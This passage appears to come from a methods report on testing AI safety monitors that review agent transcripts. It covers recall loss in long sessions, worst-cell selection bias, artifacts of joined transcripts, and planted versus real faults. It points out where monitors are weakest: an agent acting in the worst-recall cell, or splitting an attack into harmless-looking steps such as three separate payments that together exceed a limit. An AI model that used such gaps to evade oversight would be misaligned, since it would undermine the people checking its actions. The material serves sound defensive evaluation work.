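The mean loss is moderate, but in the worst cell the monitor misses two attacks in five. An agent that could choose when to act would aim for that cell. Recall is still 91.4% when 400,000 tokens come before the step and the run ends just after it, so most of the loss in the worst cell comes from the text that follows the step. This operator should therefore check sessions more often while they are running. With 100,000 tokens before the step and none after, recall falls by less than a point, but seven verdicts change. The false-positive rates are based on three to five alarms per cell, too few to tell whether the rates rise with length.

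The worst cell tends to look worse than it is, because it is chosen partly for its bad luck. If nine cells each had 140 cases, a true recall of 90% and independent errors, the lowest measured recall would still average about 86%. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting their worst questions on one half of the answers and measuring the loss on the other. A tester can similarly choose the worst cell on half of the runs, measure its recall on the rest, and average over many random splits.

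Each monitor needs its own table. In Xu's length test, the average over seven monitors hid the collapse of two.

### What padding cannot reproduce

Where two transcripts are joined, the project folder, the user's name or the date may suddenly change. A monitor could then examine the text around the join more closely than it would in a real session, which would make recall look too high. Rewriting names, paths and dates helps, as does padding with other work from the same project. The clean twins have the same joins, so they reveal any false alarms the joins cause. They can't show whether the joins make attacks easier to find, but a comparison with naturally long runs can.

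Planted faults can also be easier to catch than real ones. In *trajectory-judge*, some planted refunds were for the wrong amount while the agent's reply still stated the right one, which gave the judge a second clue. The judge flagged 44 of 50 planted cases of an agent stopping too early, but only 6 of 13 real cases.

People and language models may overlook such clues. Xu's first test set used pairs of values, one belonging to the customer and one to somebody else. Two leading models approved all 40 of its designs, but the wrong value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. In a later version, an automatic check found two pieces of filler that accidentally contained possible answers. A useful safeguard is to test whether a simple program can tell bad runs from their twins using only surface features, such as the length of the step. If it does better than chance, the monitor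 could be using the same clues.

The grid also moves one compact block, so a monitor that passes it could still miss an attack carried out in small parts over many steps. Levy and colleagues saw a much larger drop in accuracy when the two necessary facts were apart than when they were adjacent. Testing for this requires several actions that are harmless alone, with a varying distance between them. For the three $2,000 payments that together exceed a $5,000 limit, the tester would keep the total length fixed and place the payments 10, 100 or 300 steps apart. The clean twin could send the third payment to a different supplier.
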